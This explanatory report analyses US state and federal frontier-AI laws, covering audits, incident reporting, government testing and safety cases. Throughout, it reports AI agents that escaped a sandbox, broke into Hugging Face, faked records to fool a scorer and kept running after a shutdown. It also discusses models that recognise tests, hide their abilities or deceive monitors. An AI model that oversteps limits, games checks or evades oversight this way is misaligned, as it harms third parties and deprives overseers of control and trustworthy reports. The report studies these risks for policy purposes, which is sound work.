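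In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the charts are misleading because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. He compared the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of real tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's line would predict.

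Naam and METR may both be right, because they looked at different companies. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't released comparable figures, and METR's study covered only Anthropic. The most useful new evidence would be Anthropic's results on real research tasks and the bottleneck analysis it redacted. Mother Jones reported that Cotra, who found METR's study alarming, also wanted "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

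Some surveys give much later dates. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. To qualify as AGI, AI would have to outperform a very strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could automate its own research well before then. But the AI Futures Project expects the other occupations to follow quickly after that, so the experts must expect research automation to come much later, or to matter much less, than the project does. The institute says its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

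### Would the audits come first?

Illinois will require outside audits of large AI developers from 2028. Whether that is soon enough depends heavily on whose forecast is right, and a rough calculation can show by how much. It makes these assumptions:

- The clock starts at the Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, and audits begin on 1 January 2028, 15 months later.
- The chance of the event is the same in every month until it happens.
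- Kokotajlo's 50% by the end of 2028 is the fast forecast, which puts the median 27 months away.
- The surveyed experts' 2050 is the slow forecast. Counting to the middle of that year, the median is 285 months away. Their forecast is for AGI, so the calculation treats AGI as if it were automated research and assumes that it arrives this century.

With a median m months away, the chance that the event happens within t months is:

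P = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

This gives 1 − 2^(−15/27), or about 32%, for Kokotajlo's forecast. The first audits may not produce findings until late 2028, so the table also gives the chance by the end of that year.

| Forecast | Before audits begin | By the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast: Kokotajlo, September 2026 | 32% | 50% |
| Slow: surveyed experts, spring 2026 | 4% | 6% |

The 32% is probably too high for what Kokotajlo believed in September, because he expects progress to accelerate, so less of the probability would fall in the early months. The slow figures could be too low, because automated research could come long before AGI, or too high, because people who expect AGI in 2050 presumably think it less likely in 2027 than in the 2040s.

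In the November forecasts, Lifland and colleagues put the chance that automated research comes before the audits at over 50%, if "likely" means more than half, and Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the estimate for 2027 at slightly under 50%.

Even if audits under the Illinois law begin before AI research is automated, they will help only if auditors know what to look for. If automation comes first, audits could still find problems, but the developer would have handed its research over to AI without an independent audit under that law.

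### If superintelligence is decades away

If the surveyed experts are right that AGI will come in about 2050, Congress has more than 20 years to act. It could spend ten years on research and another ten on legislation without being late, so urgency would not justify costly restrictions now. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios. If superintelligence wasn't coming until 2050 anyway, that target would achieve nothing, while slower research might postpone useful drugs and other products.

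Other measures would be useful under almost any forecast. Ohm's liability rules would cover harm that AI agents already cause. In 2023 Blumenthal asked whether companies should have to report serious failures, as airlines do, and all the witnesses agreed. Amodei said this did not involve an important trade-off with innovation. Funding for better safety tests would also be useful, especially if the short forecasts were right.

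Uncertainty about timing is another reason to start preparing. Congress will not know which forecast was right until it is too late to act on it, and preparing too early usually does less harm than preparing too late. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing dramatic happens in 2027.

The best reply is that Congress may write the wrong requirements and then find them hard to change. Amodei's own 2023 testimony supports this, since he said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and that a test could seem reliable and later prove not to be. He also recommended that models pass safety tests before public release. A law requiring only those tests would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the July 2026 break-in. If Hobbhahn is right, a law that relied on reading models' written reasoning might already be losing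 its value.

Amodei proposed giving the law a "living element", so that officials could replace a test when they learned that it didn't work. That would require an agency expert enough to choose good tests and independent enough to impose them. Blumenthal warned that agencies often come under the influence of the industries they regulate, and also wanted people to be able to sue AI companies.

Russell proposed rules that specify unacceptable behaviour and leave companies to work out how to prevent it. One of his examples in 2023 was a kill switch that people would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. That rule would have applied to the July 2026 attack, although nobody in 2023 could have specified the right test for those agents. Like the shutdown duty in the AI Kill Switch Act, it would work only if people noticed the behaviour in time.

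## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to be able to shut down their models. Russell had suggested a shutdown requirement to the US Senate thirteen months earlier. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but within two years California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws for the companies that train the most capable models. These laws mostly require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, whereas SB 1047 would also have restricted which models they could release.

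### The bill Newsom vetoed

California's bill SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), mainly covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly shut down the training run, the model and every version of it under the developer's control.

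The company would also have needed a written safety plan, detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The plan would have had to include tests for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and the conditions for a shutdown. Critical harm included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, caused by a cyberattack on infrastructure or by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

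Like the later AI Kill Switch Act, the shutdown duty dealt only with the symptoms of misalignment. Two other duties came closer to superalignment. One would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for much beyond training and evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The other would have required a senior officer to sign an annual assessment of the risk that following the safety plan "may be insufficient" to prevent such harm. The officer would have had to consider both whether staff had followed the plan and whether it worked.

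Two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), supported the bill in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*. They wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, and they quoted Leike's parting criticism of its safety culture. They argued that developers had already promised most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and in Seoul. The bill would have forced companies to show the public that they were keeping those promises. The two had some reason to want this, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had kept its promise of computing power for the Superalignment team.

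OpenAI (2024) had written to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, two days earlier to oppose it. The letter came from Jason Kwon, who three weeks earlier had assured US senators that the company would keep its compute promise. Kwon argued that risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons were matters of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle. He said that states competing for the same few experts would spread that expertise too thinly. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

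Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly right, as Kwon objected to state officials enforcing the safety plans, but not to the plans or the shutdown duty. Saunders and Kokotajlo called the fear of an exodus contrived, because the bill would have applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. They did not expect Congress to act in time. OpenAI told Business Insider that it strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization" of its position.

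Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he thought a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether people used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. It would have held even basic functions to strict standards if a large model performed them. He wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

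Newsom's objection about settings makes sense for a system that helps decide who gets a loan, but it is less convincing for loss of control, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. His objection about size seems inconsistent with the law he signed a year later, which uses the same computing threshold. His demand for evidence was harder to answer, because SB 1047 relied on tests for unreasonable risk, and Amodei had told the Senate a year earlier that the science of testing AI was in its infancy.

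On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading AI figures to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The report that followed strongly emphasised transparency, and Wiener rewrote his next bill to match, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

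### The laws that passed

Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue over $500 million in the previous year.

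A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside evaluators and how it responds to incidents. With each new model, the company must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Materially false or misleading statements about these risks are illegal unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

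New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature first passed it. That version would have barred developers from releasing models they determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm (MultiState, *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. She thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the changes brought it into line with California's law. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

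The rewritten act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does not bar the release of models. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers the same companies as SB 53, if they develop or operate models in New York. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects as in California. Large developers must also file an ownership statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can make rules requiring further reports.

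Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, five days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the Springfield Business Journal, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. The law, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats most of California's duties and adds a yearly independent audit. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must have access to people with expertise in frontier model safety. The developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, and the developer publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted report within 30 days. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the publication and audit duties begin a year later, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency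 and audit requirements*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
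| Maximum penalty for a developer | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three enacted laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it. Under SB 1047, a first violation could have led to a $10 million penalty for a $100 million training run. Congress could pass a statute overriding all three laws, and President Trump has issued an executive order against state AI laws.

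The Illinois audit addresses a common criticism of SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes a shift towards making companies demonstrate that their safety processes are "actually operating as intended".

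That is an improvement, but a process can operate as intended and still fail to make a model safe. The Illinois auditor has to report whether the company substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but not whether that framework would keep a model under control. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, compared the law with the safeguards governments built for cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported. That comparison makes the law sound stricter than it is, because aviation regulators set a target for how rarely aircraft may crash, while Illinois lets each AI developer write the standard it has to meet.

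In September 2026 California added two laws on outside checking, SB 813 (verifiers) and AB 1405 (auditors). Such rules could make the checkers' findings more trustworthy, but there would still be no test for a system much smarter than its overseers.

### How the laws define evasion and deception

California, New York and Illinois all define catastrophic risk to include, in the same words, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage.

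Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". One kind is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Another is deception, which needs no injury but has to meet three conditions:

- The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place.
- It does so "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
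- It does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the attack probably didn't meet these definitions. Nobody was hurt, the damage was limited, and the agents faked records mainly to fool an automated scorer. It is debatable whether that was deception "against the frontier developer". The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception.

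The bigger limitation is that the reporting duty covers only symptoms of misalignment that someone has noticed. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, if a model much smarter than its overseers deceived them successfully, the developer would have nothing to report and would not be breaking the law.

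One item in the framework comes closer to superalignment by requiring developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use, including those from "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". This applies even to models that a company never releases, such as the one behind most of the July attack. But a company complies by describing an approach and following it, even if the approach doesn't work.

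### A truthful report about a model nobody can evaluate

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a new frontier model. The model passes every test in the company's framework, but the staff suspect it detects when it is being tested, and they can't follow its written reasoning. Outside evaluators can't reach a conclusion either, and the framework has no rule for this situation. The company publishes a report with the test results and adds, truthfully, that nobody knows how the model will behave in use.

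**California.** Under SB 53, the company can release the model on the day it publishes the report. It must then keep sending the state its summaries on internal use, and review its framework at least once a year. It has no incident to report, because nobody has found deception or harm. A safety employee who objects is protected from retaliation if she goes to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger". She may find that hard to show, because her complaint is that nobody can tell what the danger is.

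**New York.** The company has the same freedom to release the model, though its framework must be more detailed. It may not operate the model in the state without a current ownership statement on file, but the act contains no such ban for a model that the company admits it can't evaluate. The new office could require more information about such models, but it probably couldn't keep them off the market, since the act mentions only further reporting and publication among the duties the office might add.

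**Illinois.** From 2028, an auditor would also check that the company had run the tests it promised and described the results honestly. The company would pass, and the auditor could recommend better ways to ensure compliance, but the act doesn't require recommendations on making the model safer. Audits are annual, so this one might come months after the release.

SB 1047 would have made the same admission legally risky. The company would have had to decide whether releasing the model posed an unreasonable risk, and an officer would have had to sign an assessment of whether the safety plan might be insufficient. The officer would have found that difficult to sign with confidence after the company had publicly reported that nobody could predict the model's behaviour.

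The bill didn't say whether an unknown risk counts as an unreasonable one. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared the developer's plan with those of others with similarly powerful models. If none of them could evaluate their models, the developer might have looked no worse than the rest. New York's original prohibition would have had a similar gap, because it applied to risks that the developer had determined to exist.

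If the company's framework includes a promise not to release models that its staff can't evaluate, however, all three states could penalise it for breaking that promise. This is the closest the laws come to requiring superalignment, but it depends on the company volunteering the promise, which a cautious lawyer might advise against. The company could also remove the promise later, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

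### Disclosure as evidence for later laws

Defenders of these laws can accept most of this and reply that disclosure has to come first. Lawmakers can't write a good standard for AI systems they know little about, and the companies hold most of the information. In SB 53's findings, the legislature refers to building "a robust and transparent evidence environment" and notes that smaller models may need further legislation. Supporters see the law as a first step, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, which considers the law inadequate as a national standard, accepts that it lets independent experts criticise what companies do.

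An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes a warning that measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities suddenly improve. A disclosure law is a reasonable answer to that problem because it places little burden on developers and starts producing evidence before anyone has to choose a stricter rule.

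The hypothetical report also supports the defenders. If a company publicly admitted that it could not evaluate its own model, that would probably persuade legislators more than another forecast would. Without a duty to summarise its assessments and a ban on misleading statements, the company might have published only the passing scores.

But the laws limit how much of this evidence the public sees. Companies can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws, and the states will publish only anonymised and aggregated information about them. Because so few companies are large enough to qualify, this information may not include much detail. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles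 of AI governance, found that it matched them only partly or vaguely, and questioned whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk.

Disclosure is also least reliable for the problem superalignment addresses. If a model deceives its developer, the developer may sincerely report that the model is safe. The laws exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, so the incorrect report would be legal, and legislators would then use it as evidence. Disclosure works much better for failures that people can recognise, such as the July attack.

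Turning reports into rules also takes time. California's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, along with advice on whether the law still covers the right models. New York will start annual reports in 2028, and Illinois must produce its first by January 2029. Both states' reports will include any recommended changes to the law. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will probably automate AI research in 2027, only California's first report will come out before that happens.

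## Two federal bills that would test or audit developers

None of the three state laws requires a government agency to test models. Even the Illinois auditors check only whether a company followed its safety plan, not whether the plan works. Two bills in Congress would go further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the federal government test the most powerful models, and the FRONTIER Act would license outside organisations to judge whether the largest developers' safety measures are good enough. Under either bill, examiners, like human raters in RLHF, could have to judge a system more capable than they are.

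### Testing without a pass mark

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the states use. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Every company that builds such a system, or takes steps to start training one, would have to take part and hand over what the department asked for, which could include the code, the training data and the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training).

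A company that refused could not release the system and would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day. In New York and Illinois, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

The bill sets no safety criteria that a model must meet before release, although Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that it did. A company complies by taking part and supplying what the department requests, so it could legally release a model that had failed every test. The bill also doesn't require the department to finish testing before a model is released.

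The programme is mainly meant to inform Congress. The department would measure how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", using attacks at least as strong as those it expects in the real world. It would report the risks it found to the company. It would also have to use the results to write a detailed plan for permanent oversight, send the plan to Congress within 360 days, and update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

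Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary on a security blog, called this a "de facto regulatory scheme" because the department could demand information and companies would be fined for refusing. It predicted that active regulation would follow. It also noted that the bill provides no new funding. This is a serious weakness because testers good enough to examine these models are scarce and AI companies pay them well. Another drawback is that each additional copy of a model's weights could be stolen.

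Still, access to the weights would be an improvement. The outside investigators of the July 2026 attack could read records of what OpenAI's internal model had done, but could not test the model. Under this bill, the department could probably have demanded the weights, unless OpenAI successfully argued that a model it never meant to release was not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce".

In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote on their original bill, S. 2938. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) links to the text of that bill. The senators cited the recent hacking by AI agents and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

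### What the testers would look for

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of three characteristics, or that somebody could easily modify to have them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
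- It might be able to change or improve itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", and so put humanity in serious danger of a new kind.

The second condition is closer to what most researchers call AGI. The third makes danger part of the definition, so it is unclear whether the term would cover a system that was much smarter than people and reliably did what they intended, which is what superalignment research aims to produce. This ambiguity has little practical effect for now because the bill doesn't restrict superintelligence. It requires the department to assess whether AI could reach that level and to develop options for preventing or managing it, including "potential nationalization".

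The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is much broader than anything in the state laws and doesn't require anyone to be hurt. A system meets it by behaving contrary to its instructions, breaking its operators' rules, exceeding their intended scope, pursuing different goals or subverting oversight. OpenAI's agents did several of these things in July, but a chatbot that writes 300 words when the user asked for 200 has also behaved contrary to its instructions. Almost any model would eventually do something like this, so the testers would need their own scale of seriousness to produce meaningful figures.

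"Scheming behavior" means behaviour "to deceive human designers or operators", for example by hiding the system's true capabilities and objectives. Unlike the state definition, this definition covers deception during tests designed to provoke it and does not require an increase in catastrophic risk. This broader scope makes sense for a programme meant to catch deception early, but an examiner cannot distinguish a system that hides an ability well from one that lacks it.

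### Licensed verifiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. The bill places developers in three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below:

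| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; pay for a yearly compliance audit; normally report every three months on risks from internal use |
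| Very large | Over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A laboratory that raised billions from investors but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, even if it was training a superintelligence.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the system and set minimum requirements for safety plans, whereas the states let companies decide how strict to make their own. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If smaller models became just as dangerous, as Newsom feared when he vetoed SB 1047, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

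The yearly audit is much like the one in Illinois. The licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, has the harder job of deciding whether the company's plan and safeguards are adequate. The bill considers them adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. One natural way to read this is as a comparison of expected values:

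B > p × C

Here B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and C is the harm it would cause. If a model is expected to bring $500 billion in benefits and could cause a $10 trillion catastrophe, the standard allows a probability of up to 5%. If the company doubles its estimate of the benefits, the allowable probability doubles to 10%. Safety targets for aircraft and nuclear reactors, by contrast, limit how often accidents may happen. The verifier would also have to estimate p, and nobody yet knows how to do that for a system much smarter than people.

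A verifier would need a licence from the under secretary, who would first have to find it independent of the AI industry and its methods adequate. After each report, the company would have two weeks to explain how it would respond to any recommended corrections, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the response was enough. The bill itself doesn't require the company to make the corrections, though regulations could. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

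Fathom, a group that supports the bill, argues that competing verifiers could improve their methods as the science develops, because the law would not prescribe a single test. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work did not "hold up in the field". This is a good answer to the worry that Congress will lock in the wrong test.

It is less reassuring about rare catastrophes, because a bad verifier might approve models for years before one of them failed, and revoking its licence then would do little to make up for the harm. Verifiers would also be largely immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. Companies would choose and pay their own verifiers, so they might prefer lenient ones. The under secretary would have to notice any leniency from the verifiers' methods and reports before an accident revealed it.

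### The power to stop a model

The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition of catastrophic risk is close to the one in the state laws, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage.

In an emergency, the secretary could issue a provisional order without warning the company first. The order would last up to 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional claims against it until the secretary issued a final order. Final orders would last 90 days, and renewing one would require a new finding. A company that disobeyed an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

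The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, might not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the July attack. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and modified versions of a model. That coverage could have been useful in July, when OpenAI found another version running six days after it had supposedly shut down the whole model family. But the secretary would first have had to find a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the attack did limited damage.

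The bill's reporting duty might have helped more. Unlike the state laws, it would cover a loss of control that hurt nobody. If OpenAI had treated the events of late June as a loss of control, the government would have heard about them almost two weeks before the attack. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and staff who thought the test could safely continue might not have thought they had lost control.

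The section creating the emergency power would also bar any other official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to that section. If Congress passed both July bills as introduced, companies could use that clause to challenge some shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act.

### What a weaker examiner can learn from tests

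A test can show that a model is dangerous even if the examiner is much less capable than the model. She doesn't need to understand its reasoning to see that it has broken out of its sandbox or lied about a file whose contents she knows. She can also choose the situation, reset the model and try again thousands of times, and she only needs to catch it misbehaving once.

Showing that a model is safe is much harder. Suppose it passes n independent tests without a failure. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is the p that satisfies:

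(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n this is about 3/n, so after 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. The 0.1% figure applies only to tasks like those tested.

It also assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Kokotajlo told the Senate that models increasingly recognise tests. If a model misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise one, the chance of catching it at least once is:

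P = 1 − (1 − u × f)^n

Here u is the share of tests the model fails to recognise as tests, and f is how often it misbehaves in those. If f is 1% and the examiner runs 3,000 tests, she has a 95% chance of catching a model that fails to recognise one test in ten, but only a 3% chance of catching an equally dangerous model that fails to recognise one in a thousand.

More tests would help only up to a point, because a model that recognised every test would pass them all. Examiners need tests that look more like ordinary use, but the model may be better at recognising tests than they are at disguising them.

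Testing for abilities has a similar problem. A model that succeeds at a task can do it, but one that fails may be unable to do it, may have misunderstood, or may have failed on purpose. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would help examiners here by giving them access to the model's weights. They could then train a copy of the model to try harder at the task, or look for signs of deception in its internal activity. Neither method is dependable yet, and Wen and colleagues' probe largely failed on a model that nobody had trained to deceive.

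### Auditing the company instead

An auditor who examines a company's procedures avoids some of this difficulty because she is mostly judging people. She can find out whether staff ran the tests they promised, who received an alert, how long they took to respond and whether anyone had the authority to stop the work. She doesn't need to be as capable as the model to check these things. An audit of OpenAI in early July 2026 could have found that staff had traced an alert to agents in a hacking test and let the test continue.

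Good procedures are also worth having whatever the model is like. But, as with the Illinois audit, a company can follow a poor procedure perfectly, so checking compliance provides evidence about the model only if somebody has already shown that the procedure works.

This advantage will shrink if companies hand more of their research to AI. The auditor would then be reading records written by AI systems about work done by AI systems. Those records might be unreliable, since agents in the July test faked some of theirs. A company with few human researchers would also have few people to interview, and an audit of its procedures would become another attempt to judge the AI.

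### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must write one. The writer divides the main claim into smaller ones, gives the evidence for each and states what the argument assumes. A reviewer can then challenge any part of the argument. Test results and audits may be used as evidence, but the company also has to explain why they show the system is safe enough.

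In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. Assessing safety at that stage is sensible because a model can do harm long before anyone considers releasing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had begun leaving each other messages during training in May.

A safety case for that work could have relied on any of four claims:

- **The agents couldn't do serious damage.** This would have been hard to defend, because the tests existed to measure how well they could attack software.
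- **The sandbox would hold them.** Agents had already reached the internet by 26 May.
- **Staff would notice an escape and stop it.** In June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff let the test go on.
- **The agents wouldn't try to escape.** OpenAI later found that cheating had increased as training continued.

By the end of June, a careful reviewer with access to the company's records could have rejected the first three claims without being nearly as good at hacking as the agents. Checking the fourth would have required studying the training runs. A safety case would have been a useful safeguard here if the reviewer had been able to delay the work.

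A safety case would be weaker for a superintelligence. Nobody could claim that the system was incapable of serious damage, and people could rely on containment and monitoring only if they could anticipate what a much cleverer system might try. The whole argument would then depend on the claim that the system wouldn't try to cause harm, which the company could support only if it had solved superalignment. Writing a safety case wouldn't solve superalignment, but it would make the company admit that its argument depended on a solution.

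The reviewer would have other difficulties too. The company chooses the evidence and may leave out what doesn't fit. A long argument can contain a mistake that neither side finds, as in the debates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues studied. If AI systems help write the case, the reviewer is again judging the work of something that may be more capable than she is. Engels and colleagues' estimates suggest that her chance of success falls as the gap in capability grows.

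### Who has to prove what

The main advantage of a safety case has more to do with what happens when the evidence is inconclusive than with the quality of the evidence. One example is the company discussed earlier, which truthfully reports that nobody can tell how its new model will behave.

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the company gives the Energy Department its weights. The department's testers can't reach a conclusion either, and they tell Congress so. The company can still release the model, because it has taken part in the testing.

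Under the FRONTIER Act, an honest verifier would have to report that it could not show that the benefits outweighed the risk. The company would then have to reply, and might promise more tests. To stop the release, however, the secretary of commerce would have to find that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and show adequate evidence for the order at a hearing. Uncertainty about the risk seems unlikely to meet that standard.

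If the law required an acceptable safety case before release, the company would have to show that the model was safe, and the government would not have to show that it was dangerous. The same uncertainty would then have the opposite result, preventing release until the company had an acceptable case.

This rule could keep useful, safe systems off the market for years simply because nobody could prove they were safe. That would be absurd for ordinary software, but it is easier to defend for a system that might be impossible to withdraw after a failure. People who think such systems are far off, or who worry about losing a race with China, will still think the rule gives up too much.

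Neither bill contains such a rule. The FRONTIER Act might allow one, because the under secretary sets the minimum requirements for safety plans and companies have to follow their plans. A regulation could require each plan to include a safety case before any large training run. Companies would probably challenge the regulation in court, and a future under secretary could drop it.

### Displacing state law

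Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside auditing, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI. According to Trahan's office, the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

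This provision has no end date. The often-mentioned three-year limit comes from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June and later split into separate bills. The draft would have displaced state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed it. It would also have displaced laws that don't address catastrophic risk, such as a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. One safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

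State lawmakers also objected. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a letter from 203 of them, in 42 states, warning that the industry would use the three-year freeze in court to strike down state measures. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own AI safety bill had failed after the White House opposed it, signed the letter. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate in December, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Fiefia attributed the three-year limit to the FRONTIER Act, but the provision in the bill as filed is permanent.

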